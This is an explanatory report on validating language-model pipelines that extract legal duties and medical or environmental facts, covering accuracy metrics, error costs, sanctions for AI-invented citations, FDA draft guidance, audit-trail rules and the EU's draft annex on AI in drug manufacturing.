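# Extracting obligations and facts with language models in law, medicine and environmental compliance: accuracy, audit trails and validation

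## What is extracted, and how accuracy is measured

Structured extraction converts ordinary documents into records with fixed fields, which a database or a compliance calendar can hold. Law firms, hospitals, companies and public agencies now use language models to list who must do what by when under a statute or permit, and to extract facts from medical files, such as the date a patient's cancer progressed. An extraction pipeline is the whole chain of steps from source document to finished record, including parsing the file, calling the model, checking its output and human review.

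Here is an invented permit condition for a factory that releases treated water into a river:

> Condition 4.2. Once the treatment plant is in operation, the permit holder shall send the regulator a report of discharges from outfall W1 within 28 days of the end of each calendar quarter, unless there was no discharge from W1 in that quarter.

The pipeline should turn it into this record:

| Field | Value |
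|---|---|
| Party | Permit holder |
| Action | Send the regulator a report of the quarter's discharges from outfall W1 |
| Condition | The treatment plant is in operation |
| Exception | No discharge from W1 in the quarter |
| Deadline | 28 days after the quarter ends (28 April, 28 July, 28 October, 28 January) |
| Source passage | Condition 4.2, copied word for word |

Each record holds one obligation, which is a duty that a law, permit or contract places on a named party, along with its conditions, exceptions and deadline. For example, if the record of a reporting duty omits the exception for quarters with no discharge, or the condition that the duty starts when the plant opens, the compliance calendar will list reports that are not due.

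Published schemas divide such a sentence in other ways. *Compliance-to-Code* (2025), which turns financial regulations into program code, uses four parts: subject, condition, constraint and contextual information. Exceptions and the source share the last of these. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), a standard for writing legal rules in machine-readable form, can treat an exception as a rule of its own. Condition 4.2 would then become two rules:

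- plant in operation, quarter ended ⇒ report due
- no discharge in the quarter ⇒ no report due

After a quarter without a discharge, both rules apply and their conclusions conflict. Under the logic OASIS describes, software draws neither conclusion unless someone has recorded that the second rule overrides the first. An exception is therefore of little use unless it is linked to the main duty.

Conditions can be hard to state precisely, even for people. The European Commission (2024) expressed a reporting duty in EU law as two if-then rules. Under the original wording, "the conclusion as to whether or not an amendment is necessary" must come with detailed reasons, and a legislative proposal must accompany the report if necessary. The Commission's first rule requires a justification if no amendment is necessary, and its second requires a proposal if one is. But the original wording seems to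 require reasons for either conclusion, so the first rule is arguably narrower than the law.

### Duties and facts

In law, the source documents are mostly statutes, contracts and company filings, and sometimes court judgments. In medicine, they are clinical notes, adverse-event reports (accounts of harm that a drug or device may have caused) and manufacturing records. In environmental compliance, they are permits, rules and monitoring reports. Environmental enforcement involves more material. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on this work, lists pollution facts, monitoring records, emission standards, evidence, statutory rules and procedural requirements, which an inspector has to read together.

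Some of these documents create duties and others state facts, and duties and facts need different kinds of record. Condition 4.2 binds the permit holder whether or not anyone sends a report. A statement that the permit holder sent one on 20 April is a factual claim, and it could be wrong. OASIS classes duties as prescriptive statements and facts as factual statements.

A record of a fact needs a subject, a value, a date and a source, and often the degree of certainty expressed in the source. For example, if a clinical note reads "CT 3 March, suspicious for progression in liver", recording only "progression, 3 March" would present a suspicion as a confirmed finding. Medical extraction mostly concerns facts of this kind, while legal extraction mostly concerns duties.

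Environmental paperwork often puts an obligation and a fact on the same line. A permit reporting form from the Environment Agency, the regulator for England, gives a carbon monoxide limit of 50 mg/m³, averaged over the sample period, and has a space for the operator's result. The limit is part of an obligation, and the result is a fact. A footnote defines the result as the maximum value during the reporting period, expressed in the same terms as the limit. A pipeline that entered the quarterly mean from a laboratory report would get the fact wrong, even though the number and the document were genuine.

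The source of a fact also matters. In *Automated Call for Action*, Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026) built a screening system for two Dutch coke plants that sets permit conditions alongside the factory's own incident notices, hourly air readings and residents' complaints. The 2025 data contained 707 incidents and 813 complaints. Jurkevicius and Hsu treat a complaint as an unverified observation that provides useful context but is never, by itself, a sign that the factory broke its permit.

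### Kinds of obligation

A reporting obligation requires someone to send information to an authority: "The operator shall send the regulator a discharge report each quarter." A behavioural obligation governs conduct: "The operator shall keep the discharge below 25 °C." A disclosure obligation requires publication: "The operator shall publish its yearly discharge totals on its website." *EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of labelled sentences from EU legislation, uses this division and credits it to *Reporting Obligations* (Marcus and Thomadakis, 2025), a study for the European Parliament.

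The study gives a practical reason to keep types of obligation separate. The European Commission wanted to cut duplicate reporting under EU sustainability law, including the directives on sustainability reporting and due diligence. Once Marcus and Thomadakis separated reporting obligations from those governing behaviour, they found no explicit overlap between the two directives' reporting obligations. The due diligence directive requires companies to find and prevent harm in their supply chains, and the reporting directive requires them to report on it. An extraction tool that labelled both as "sustainability duties" would have suggested a legal duplication that did not exist. The study did find a real burden, because companies often use the same data systems for both.

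The labels need to be defined carefully, because two teams using different definitions could label the same article differently. Marcus and Thomadakis use "reporting" and "disclosure" almost interchangeably for the reporting directive, whereas Koniaris and colleagues exclude public disclosure from reporting.

A second classification concerns deontic modality, the force of a rule: whether it requires an act, allows it, forbids it or merely advises it. *ComplianceNLP* (2026), a system for financial regulation, sorts sentences into four classes, for which these are invented examples:

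| Modality | Example |
|---|---|
| Obligation | The operator shall test the alarm every month. |
| Permission | The operator may store up to 200 litres of solvent on site. |
| Prohibition | The operator shall not discharge solvent to the river. |
| Recommendation | The operator should inspect the tank after heavy rain. |

Three of the four have exact definitions in deontic logic, which the philosopher G. H. von Wright proposed in 1951. *Literature Review* (2019), a survey of ways to formalise contracts, explains that the logic starts from one operator, Oφ, meaning that φ is obligatory. An act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it (Pφ ⇔ ¬O¬φ), and prohibited if there is an obligation to refrain from it (Fφ ⇔ O¬φ). This basic logic does not represent deadlines or conditions, so the record for Condition 4.2 needs separate fields for them.

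The scheme does not cover recommendations. Under the OASIS standard's definition, failing to perform an obligation results in a violation, but an operator who skips an advisory inspection has violated nothing. The scheme does cover exceptions, because OASIS counts a derogation from an obligation as a "strong" permission. The last clause of Condition 4.2 is such a permission, since it lets the permit holder omit a report that would otherwise be due.

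Modal verbs such as "shall" don't reliably show whether a contract sentence gives a party a duty or a right. In *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) collected labels for 7,092 sentences from 23 lease contracts, along with the words that expressed each duty or right. "Shall" made up 44.6% of those words and phrases, but it marked entitlements and releases from duty as well as obligations. In "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord", it puts an obligation on the tenant and gives the landlord an entitlement, so the label depends on the party. About a fifth of the marked passages used no modal verb, only phrases such as "agrees to" or "is responsible for". A keyword search for "shall" and "must" would miss those and return many sentences that place no duty on the party in question.

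### What "domain-specific" can mean

Vendors and researchers call many extraction tools "domain-specific", a label that covers at least three designs and is not in itself evidence of accuracy. Some teams fine-tune a model, continuing its training on examples from the field. *ComplianceNLP* starts from LEGAL-BERT, a 2020 model for legal text, and trains it on 8,742 sentences that compliance experts labelled in US securities, EU investment and international banking rules. Other teams give an unmodified general model a fixed schema and prompts. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) does this with DeepSeek V3 for Italian tax judgments, and *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-5-mini to extract about 676,000 provisions from US federal rules. A general model can also work from a controlled document collection, with a search step that fetches relevant passages before the model writes.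 Jurkevicius and Hsu ran GPT-5.1 and two smaller GPT-5 models this way on 42 permit conditions, after removing eight revoked ones from the regulator's file. The designs differ in upkeep. When a permit changes, someone has to replace a document in the collection, whereas a fine-tuned model may need more training if the kind of text or the definition of an obligation changes.

### Precision, recall and F1

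To score a pipeline, experts first read the same documents and write down the correct answers. These reference labels are often called a gold standard. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct. Recall is the share of the document's relevant items that the pipeline found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that is closer to the lower figure.

Suppose a permit holds 50 obligations. The pipeline returns 48 items, of which 45 are correct, each matching a different obligation.

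- Precision = 45 / 48 = 93.75%
- Recall = 45 / 50 = 90%
- F1 = 2 × 0.9375 × 0.90 / (0.9375 + 0.90) ≈ 91.8%

The pipeline has made three false entries and missed five obligations. A reviewer can catch the false entries by checking the output list, but someone has to go back to the permit to find the missed obligations.

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. A pipeline that returned 200 items for the same permit, including all 50 obligations, would have perfect recall but only 25% precision. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) warns of this pattern, in which very high recall is a symptom of systematic error. The pipeline's low F1, 40%, would reveal the problem, but F1 doesn't show whether precision or recall is higher. If the figures in the worked example were swapped, so that precision was 90% and recall 93.75%, F1 would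 still be 91.8%. Anyone who cares more about missed obligations than false alarms therefore needs to see both precision and recall.

The scores also depend on what counts as correct. Koniaris and colleagues accept an extracted passage only if its boundaries match the reference exactly. That test checks only the text of the passage, but entries in a compliance calendar must also have the right party and date. If four of the 45 correct items had the wrong deadline, a scorer who required every field to be right would credit only 41. Precision would fall to 85.4% and recall to 82%, even though the pipeline's output would be the same.

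Even the total of 50 depends on how obligations are counted, and two recall figures are comparable only if both use the same counting rules. Spangher and colleagues told their model to extract "deontic units", each a single permission, obligation, prohibition, condition or exception. Condition 4.2 is one obligation in the record above, but under that definition it could yield three units. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses a broader prompt that also includes recommendations. Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act are continuous prose with no numbered list of requirements. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) arrives at 87 requirements by splitting the text into its smallest addressable units and then applying four exclusion rules. One of those rules removed six statements directed at the European Commission, at the bodies that certify products or at parts of the Act itself. A pipeline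 that returned those six would lose precision against this list, though they are real provisions of the Act.

### How far the experts agree

Reference labels are human judgements, and qualified people differ. Kappa measures how far two of them agree beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them used each label. Full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

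Suppose two lawyers each sort 100 sentences into obligations and everything else. Both mark 40 as obligations and both reject 45, so they agree on 85%. The first lawyer marked 48 in all and the second 47, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 50% (0.48 × 0.47 + 0.52 × 0.53). Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0.70. In a second set of 100 sentences, obligations are rare. Both lawyers mark the same five sentences, each marks five more that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 85. They agree on 90%, but because each marks only one sentence in ten, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44.

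For their lease contracts, Sancheti and colleagues report an average of 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, and call that substantial for such a hard task. Their annotators were online workers who had passed a ten-question test. Lawyers might have agreed more or less than they did.

How people produce the labels affects which errors they can detect. Spangher and colleagues had annotators check 50 of the model's labels from each of eleven steps in their pipeline, and the labels were 95% accurate. Checking a model's output is quick and, for extracted items, can measure precision, but measuring recall requires someone to read the source without seeing the model's list. *From Judgments to Issues* had two legal experts annotate the same 50 judgments, and it uses the same metrics to score the model against the experts and the experts against each other. If the model agrees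 with one expert about as often as the other expert does, those labels are of little use for measuring further gains in accuracy.

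## Why mistakes cost more in regulated work

An error rate that does little harm when software sorts news articles can be expensive when it lists legal duties. The case for a stricter standard in law, medicine and environmental compliance has four premises:

1. A duty binds the regulated party whether or not the software found it.
2. The regulated party stays liable for a breach, even if the software caused it.
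3. A missed duty leaves nothing in the output for a reviewer to notice.
4. One wrong field spreads into calendars, reports and signed certifications.

### Who answers for a missed duty

A drug manufacturer in Michigan distributed drugs without process validation, the testing that shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product to specification. The firm told inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had not known validation was legally required because the requirement had never appeared in its AI agent's output. FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), still treated the omission as a violation, as the consulting firm Exponent (2026) describes. The agency also cited the firm for failing to review specifications, procedures and control records that AI had helped to write, according to RAPS's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug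 manufacturing*. It did not object to the use of AI as such.

Penalties can grow for as long as a missed duty goes unnoticed. Under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on discharges to rivers and other waters, the current maximum civil penalty is $68,445 per day for each violation, according to eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*. That figure dates from January 2025. The White House budget director told agencies to keep the 2025 levels in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped statisticians from producing the price data needed for the yearly adjustment (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

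Suppose the factory in Condition 4.2 were in the United States and filed its quarterly report 30 days late because the pipeline had missed the condition. If a court counted each day of delay as a day of violation, the maximum penalty would be 30 × $68,445, or $2,053,350. If the Environmental Protection Agency imposed the penalty itself instead of going to court, the maximum would be $27,378 a day and $342,218 in total, a cap that a continuing violation would reach on its thirteenth day at that rate. Actual penalties can be far smaller.

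Courts hold lawyers responsible for invented citations in much the same way. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, a US federal appeals court sanctioned two lawyers over briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations (Bush, 2026). Each had to pay $15,000, and together they had to cover their opponents' legal fees on appeal and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The court made no express finding that AI had produced the citations and didn't need one, because it held that a lawyer must have read and verified every citation, whatever its source.

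Intent affected how much the lawyers had to pay. The rule on frivolous appeals, which covers fees and costs, applies even to inadvertent conduct, so they could have had to pay their opponents' fees even for an honest mistake. The court imposed the $15,000 fines under a separate power that requires bad faith.

### Errors that leave no trace

A reader can at least check an invented citation. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with a database of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find.

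Errors about real cases are harder to catch. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a reply brief that she had drafted largely or entirely with AI and had not verified. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. For example, the lawyer cited one earlier decision as reversing a sanctions award when it had affirmed one. A lookup tool would have confirmed only that the decision exists. The sanction also reflected the lawyer's evasive answers when the court asked what had happened.

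Omissions are even harder to catch. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes left out of AI-written briefs good arguments that the client had made in earlier filings. A reader can't tell from the new brief that anything is missing, so the only safeguard Hicks offers is a lawyer who knows the client and the case. A missed permit condition is also hard to notice because the compliance calendar looks complete without it.

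For this reason, counts of court cases are a poor measure of missed duties. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks, with a few exceptions, decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. More than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve people representing themselves.

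Elrod wrote in February that the problem was getting worse, but the quarterly counts have since fallen. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models, and he considers the total small. The counts exclude any duty that a pipeline left out without anyone noticing, because no court would have ruled on it.

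### How one wrong field spreads

US drug companies must report side effects to the FDA, and the deadline depends on how they classify each event. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires companies to report an event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Most other events can go in a periodic report, which is due quarterly for the first three years after approval and then yearly.

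In a hypothetical case, FDA approved a drug on 1 January 2020, and on 5 January 2026 the company learns that a patient went to hospital with a reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention. The company must report the event to FDA by 20 January 2026. If the pipeline gets one yes-or-no field wrong and records the event as "not serious", the event goes into the next annual report instead, which is due by 2 March 2027, more than 13 months later.

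The error would then carry over into other records and duties. Each case report must state whether it is a 15-day alert, and the annual report must analyse all the alerts from the period. The company must also investigate each alert promptly and send any new information within another 15 days. It would get all of this wrong. Under the rule, FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to keep records and make the required reports.

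Small errors in the "unexpected" field matter just as much. If the label mentions only hepatitis, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) counts as unexpected because it is more severe. A pipeline that recorded the necrosis as hepatitis would turn an urgent report into a routine one. Choosing the wrong date carries a similar risk. A single case report includes the dates of the event, the treatment, the company's receipt of the information and its submission of the report, but only the date of receipt starts the 15-day clock.

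Legal arguments can also depend on a single fact. In *Whiting*, one brief argued that the trial court had imposed sanctions on its own initiative, without giving notice. But the city had filed a motion asking for them. Bush points out that the whole argument about notice depended on this misstatement.

### When to flag a doubtful item

We can use these costs to set a rule for which passages a reviewer should see. Let p be the probability that a passage contains an obligation, C_FP the cost of a false alert and C_FN the cost of a missed duty.

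- Flagging the passage has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Leaving it out has an expected cost of p × C_FN.

Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a false alert takes $50 of a reviewer's time and a missed duty costs $50,000. Flagging a passage is then worthwhile if the probability that it contains a duty is above 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1%. At that probability, a reviewer reads about 1,000 false alerts for every real duty, and those alerts together cost about as much as missing the duty.

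The threshold rises quickly as the stakes fall:

| Cost of a missed duty | Threshold, if a false alert costs $50 |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.1% |
| $5,000 | 1% |
| $500 | 9% |
| $50 | 50% |

The cost of a missed duty, C_FN, is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes, including those where someone spots the omission in time, so using the statutory maximum would be a mistake. If a missed condition has a 2% chance of leading to a $100,000 loss and otherwise costs nothing, C_FN is $2,000 and the threshold is 2.4%.

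The rule also requires the model's probabilities to match how often passages are actually obligations. If a model assigns a 0.1% probability to a group of passages and 1% of them turn out to be obligations, the pipeline will discard passages it should have flagged. A team can check the probabilities only by comparing them with reference labels. Many pipelines return only yes or no. Teams using them can only approximate the rule, for instance by instructing the model to include doubtful passages.

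With different costs, the same formula favours precision. Suppose an extra supporting citation would be worth $100 to a client if it is real, and would cost the lawyer $15,000 if it is fake. The lawyer should include it only if the probability that it is real exceeds 15,000 / 15,100, or 99.3%. The loss can also be larger than $15,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed case-terminating sanctions on a lawyer over false AI citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Sanctions cases support requiring high precision in documents that go to a court, but they are weak evidence for requiring high recall, even though they are often cited as a reason for caution about AI in general.

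### How small error rates add up

Accuracy per field can be much higher than accuracy per record. If each field is correct with probability a, and errors are independent, a record with n fields is entirely correct with probability aⁿ. The table shows this probability for records with 14 and 34 fields; the FDA rule lists 34 items for a side-effect case report.

| Accuracy per field | 14 fields all right | 34 fields all right |
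|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 17% |
| 99% | 87% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Errors are rarely independent in practice. A blurred scan, for example, can spoil several fields of one record. With 14 fields at 99% accuracy, the share of perfect records could be as high as 99%, if all the errors fell in the same few records, or as low as 86%, if no two errors shared a record. The 87% expected if errors were independent is therefore close to the worst case. At 95% accuracy the range is much wider, from 30% to 95%, so a team that wants to know how many records are fully correct has to count them directly.

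Small miss rates add up over a long document. At 96% recall, a pipeline misses an average of eight conditions in a permit with 200. That average is the same whether or not the errors are independent, but their pattern affects how the misses are spread across permits. If the pipeline tends to skip whole appendices, most permits may lose nothing while a few lose dozens of conditions. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 200 conditions is only about 0.03%, and raising it to 50% would require recall of about 99.65%.

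The two kinds of error also combine. A pipeline with 96% recall finds 192 of the 200 conditions. If each record has 14 fields and each field is 99% accurate, about 167 of those records are entirely correct. The other roughly 33 conditions are missing or contain an error, even though recall and field accuracy are both above 95%.

### Three objections

The threshold formula sets the cost of every false alert at $50, but a long run of false alerts can make reviewers careless. For example, on the permit with 200 conditions, a pipeline's strict setting might find 192 conditions and add 20 false alerts, while its loose setting might find 199 and add 2,000. If each missed duty costs $50,000, finding the seven extra conditions saves $350,000 and the 1,980 extra false alerts cost $99,000, so the loose setting seems clearly better if reviewers stay equally careful.

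That comparison assumes that the reviewer reads the 2,000th alert as carefully as the first. If the volume leads the reviewer to dismiss 5% of the real conditions by mistake, only 189 of the 199 reach the calendar, fewer than under the strict setting. The advantage in coverage disappears once the reviewer wrongly dismisses more than about 3.5%. A very low threshold is therefore safe only if the team also limits alerts per reviewer, or sorts them so that those most likely to be real and most expensive to miss come first.

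Many errors in regulated work have minor consequences, so error thresholds should be set by type of duty and type of field. Bush didn't count typos and sloppy citations in *Whiting*, and would have listed far more errors otherwise. In a side-effect report, a wrong answer on seriousness can change the deadline, but a wrong patient weight usually doesn't. Penalties also vary by duty. The eCFR list of federal environmental penalties includes a maximum of $2,353 under the pesticide law and one of $124,426 under the Clean Air Act. A single error tolerance would be too strict for some duties and too lax for others. Tolerating minor errors doesn't excuse a pipeline that misses duties with large penalties.

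The most important objection is that people also make mistakes, and studies of medical records have measured how often. All four premises apply equally to human readers. A duty that a person overlooks still binds the company, and a condition that a person skips is also missing from the calendar. If manual reading misses 12 of the 200 conditions and the pipeline misses eight, the lower number is a reason to adopt the pipeline. The argument therefore sets a standard for the whole process, but it is no reason to prefer people to software.

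It may favour using both. If the person and the pipeline in that example missed conditions independently, both would miss the same condition only 0.24% of the time (6% × 4%), or about once in every two such permits. Their mistakes will probably overlap more than that, since both are likely to miss conditions in badly drafted text. They will overlap even more if the person starts from the pipeline's list instead of reading the permit separately.

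A pipeline that misreads a standard clause can make the same mistake in every permit that contains it, whereas ten people reading ten permits will tend to make different mistakes. A company with 300 sites could therefore breach the same duty at all of them. An average error rate doesn't measure whether errors repeat across permits, so a low average is not enough to show that the pipeline is safer than the people it replaces.

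### When recall should outweigh precision

Recall should take priority over precision when a person will review the pipeline's list before anyone acts on it, and when missing an item would be far worse than spending time rejecting a false one. The first pass through a new permit usually meets both conditions, as does screening incoming messages for serious side effects. The FDA rule also makes false alarms less harmful in that screening, because a company that sends a report is not admitting that its drug caused the harm.

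Precision should come first when the output goes straight to a court, a regulator or a patient's record, because no reviewer has a chance to catch a false item before it does damage. It should also come first when reviewers already have more alerts than they can read carefully.

Many workflows need high recall at one stage and high precision at another. A drug company can flag possible side effects generously on the day they arrive, but the finished case report needs the right dates and classifications, and the company may submit it to FDA only once. For minor duties, where a miss does about as much harm as a false alert, the threshold for flagging is 50% and there is no reason to favour recall.

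## What regulators, courts and professional bodies require

The main US and EU rules for this work set no minimum precision, recall or F1. Some make a named person responsible for the finished document. Others call for the company to set its own acceptance criterion before testing, which is the performance level the pipeline must reach before anyone uses it.

In February 2026, trade associations asked European medicines regulators for templates, checklists and worked examples of the evidence a company needs when it uses AI. The regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because many issues depend on context, and that companies remain responsible for compliance, according to meeting notes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA (2026)).

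These documents differ in legal force. FDA's regulation on electronic records, the federal rule on court filings, the US environmental certification rules and the EU AI Act are binding law. FDA's guidance on AI and Europe's annex on AI in drug manufacturing are drafts. The American Bar Association's opinion on generative AI is professional guidance. Departing from a draft does not itself break the law, but an inspector can still ask a company how it knows its safety reports are complete.

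### FDA's seven steps

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It covers both information that FDA uses in its decisions and steps that companies take to comply with FDA rules. Its examples include the processing of side-effect reports, so it applies to a pipeline that reads those reports.

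The draft excludes AI used in drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as managing internal workflows or drafting a submission, provided this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That condition can bring ordinary office software back into scope. For example, a tool that assigns incoming emails to staff seems to manage an internal workflow. But if it also moves some emails to a folder that no one opens for a month, the company can miss the deadline for a 15-day report, and the exclusion arguably no longer applies.

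The FDA illustrates only the first three steps, using invented examples set in a clinical trial and a factory. The table applies all seven steps to a hypothetical pipeline that screens messages to a drug company for reports of side effects.

| Step | Side-effect screening |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question of interest | Does this message report an event that is both serious and unexpected, and so due at FDA within 15 days? |
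| 2. Define the context of use | The model classifies every message. A safety reviewer reads those it marks as serious and unexpected, and no one reads the rest. |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High. A missed event could lead to harm, and the model alone decides which messages go unread. |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Specify the model version, the test messages, how experts will label them, the metrics and the acceptance criteria. |
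| 5. Carry out the plan | Run that version on the test messages and score it. |
| 6. Document the results and any deviations | Report the scores, and explain any change of plan, such as leaving out handwritten letters. |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use | If it misses too many events, have a reviewer read every message, improve the model, add other controls or abandon the use. |

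The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering the question of interest, including whether other evidence is also used to answer it. A model that is adequate for sorting a queue when staff read every message the same day could be inadequate for deciding which messages they never read.

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence, and rises with either. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence behind a decision. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong, and FDA recommends considering both how severe and how likely that harm is.

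In FDA's clinical example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the factory example, a model checks photographs of vials for the right fill volume. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium.

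Adding a reviewer to the side-effect pipeline would likewise reduce only the model's influence. A missed reaction is equally harmful whoever misses it, and FDA tells companies to rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model. The reviewer must also supply separate evidence. In the table's design, the reviewer sees only what the model flagged, so can't check the messages it rejected. A reviewer who classified every message before seeing the model's answer would provide evidence much more like the factory's second measurement.

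The FDA asks companies to evaluate the person and the model together when a person takes part in the decision. Suppose the model flags 96% of the reportable events and the reviewer wrongly dismisses 2% of those. Together they catch about 94% (0.96 × 0.98). If the reviewer read every message and also found half of the events the model missed, the two would catch about 96% (0.94 + 0.02). A test of the model alone would give 96% in both cases.

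The plan in step 4 should include an acceptance criterion. FDA lists recall, precision and F1 among the possible metrics and asks for a confidence interval with every estimate, but it sets no minimum for any of them. It asks for stricter criteria, described in more detail, when model risk is high. The test data should be independent of the development data, for instance from a different health system. The company should also describe how it produced the reference labels and how well that method performs.

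FDA asks a company that starts from a pretrained model to specify the dataset used for pretraining. This is difficult for users of commercial language models because vendors rarely disclose that dataset in full. FDA qualifies its list of requested information with "as applicable", so a company could explain the gap and rely more on its own tests.

Companies that monitor side effects after a drug's approval don't usually send this kind of documentation to FDA. They keep it according to their own procedures and provide it on request, for example during an inspection. FDA accepts that they may complete all seven steps without consulting the agency first.

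The FDA draft is labelled "Not for Implementation", and *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) still cited it as a draft in August 2026. By then FDA had lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported doubts about how quickly the agency's AI plans would proceed. A final version would still not be law, because FDA guidance generally creates no enforceable duties. Under an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), but the old and new terms both appear on its pages during the change, so a search for the final version should include both.

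### Audit trails for drug records

FDA's regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, is already binding and applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require a company to keep or submit, including the records behind side-effect reports. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let FDA inspect and copy it.

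An audit trail has to preserve both the original and corrected values, along with the time of the correction. If a pipeline marks a reaction as "not serious" at 09:14 and a reviewer changes the field to "serious" at 11:02, a database that overwrote the first value would lose the evidence that the pipeline had been wrong. The rule on side-effect reporting requires companies to keep these records, including raw data, for ten years.

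Section 11.10(e) dates from 1997 and refers to operators, not to models, prompts or model versions. A company could therefore log every entry and still be unable to reconstruct why the pipeline output "not serious". A log also doesn't show whether an entry is accurate, because it records a wrong date in the same way as a right one. Section 11.10(a) separately requires companies to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and consistent intended performance, but it sets no numerical threshold.

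In 2003 guidance, FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's clauses on validation and audit trails, and recommended that companies use a documented risk assessment to decide how far to apply them. It did not relax the underlying duties to keep records. A company would struggle to justify having no audit trail for a data field that determines whether a report is due in 15 days or a year.

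### Europe's draft annex on drug manufacturing

In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI for the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S's *Annex 22* concerns critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always give identical outputs). The draft explicitly states that language models, which usually choose each word partly at random, "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

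A pipeline that reads batch records to help decide whether a batch can go on sale would almost certainly be critical, while one that lists new regulations for the training department probably would not. The draft allows language models in non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. It applies only to manufacturing, so it doesn't cover side-effect reports. EMA is preparing separate question-and-answer guidance on AI in drug safety monitoring and expects to consult on it in spring 2027, according to its June meeting notes (EMA (2026)).

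Of these instruments, the draft comes closest to setting a numerical threshold, though only for the models it covers. Before testing starts, a subject expert must set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. If staff who read batch records by hand find 94% of the deviations, a model that replaces them needs a recall of at least 94%.

The rule is harder to apply when one metric improves and another gets worse. Suppose the model finds 96% of the deviations, but only 80% of its alerts are real, compared with 95% of the staff's alerts. On a strict reading the model fails, even though it misses fewer deviations than the staff do. The draft has no method for weighing one metric against the other, so the result may depend on which metrics the expert chose. The rule also assumes that the company knows how well its staff perform, but Drapeau writes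 that most organisations have never measured this.

The public consultation drew about 1,300 comments. A leading objection was that the annex should not prohibit a technology outright. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many respondents wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is, what the tool is for and which controls apply to it. In February, industry associations likewise asked EMA to allow language models even in critical applications if a robust risk framework supports them.

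Drapeau adds that drug makers already manage variable processes. Tests that use living cells give varying results, as do people, and companies handle this with preset limits, monitoring and training. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a deterministic model can make the same mistake in every batch record. A company could get nearly identical outputs each time by running an open-weight language model with fixed weights and no random sampling, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

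There is a better case for the exclusion in the draft's other controls, which Drapeau argues are difficult to apply to language models:

- A company can't show that its test documents were absent from training data that it has never seen.
- A model's explanation of an answer is more generated text, and may not reflect what produced the answer.
- The probability that a model assigns to its words is not the probability that a statement is true.
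- A vendor can change a hosted model without the customer noticing.

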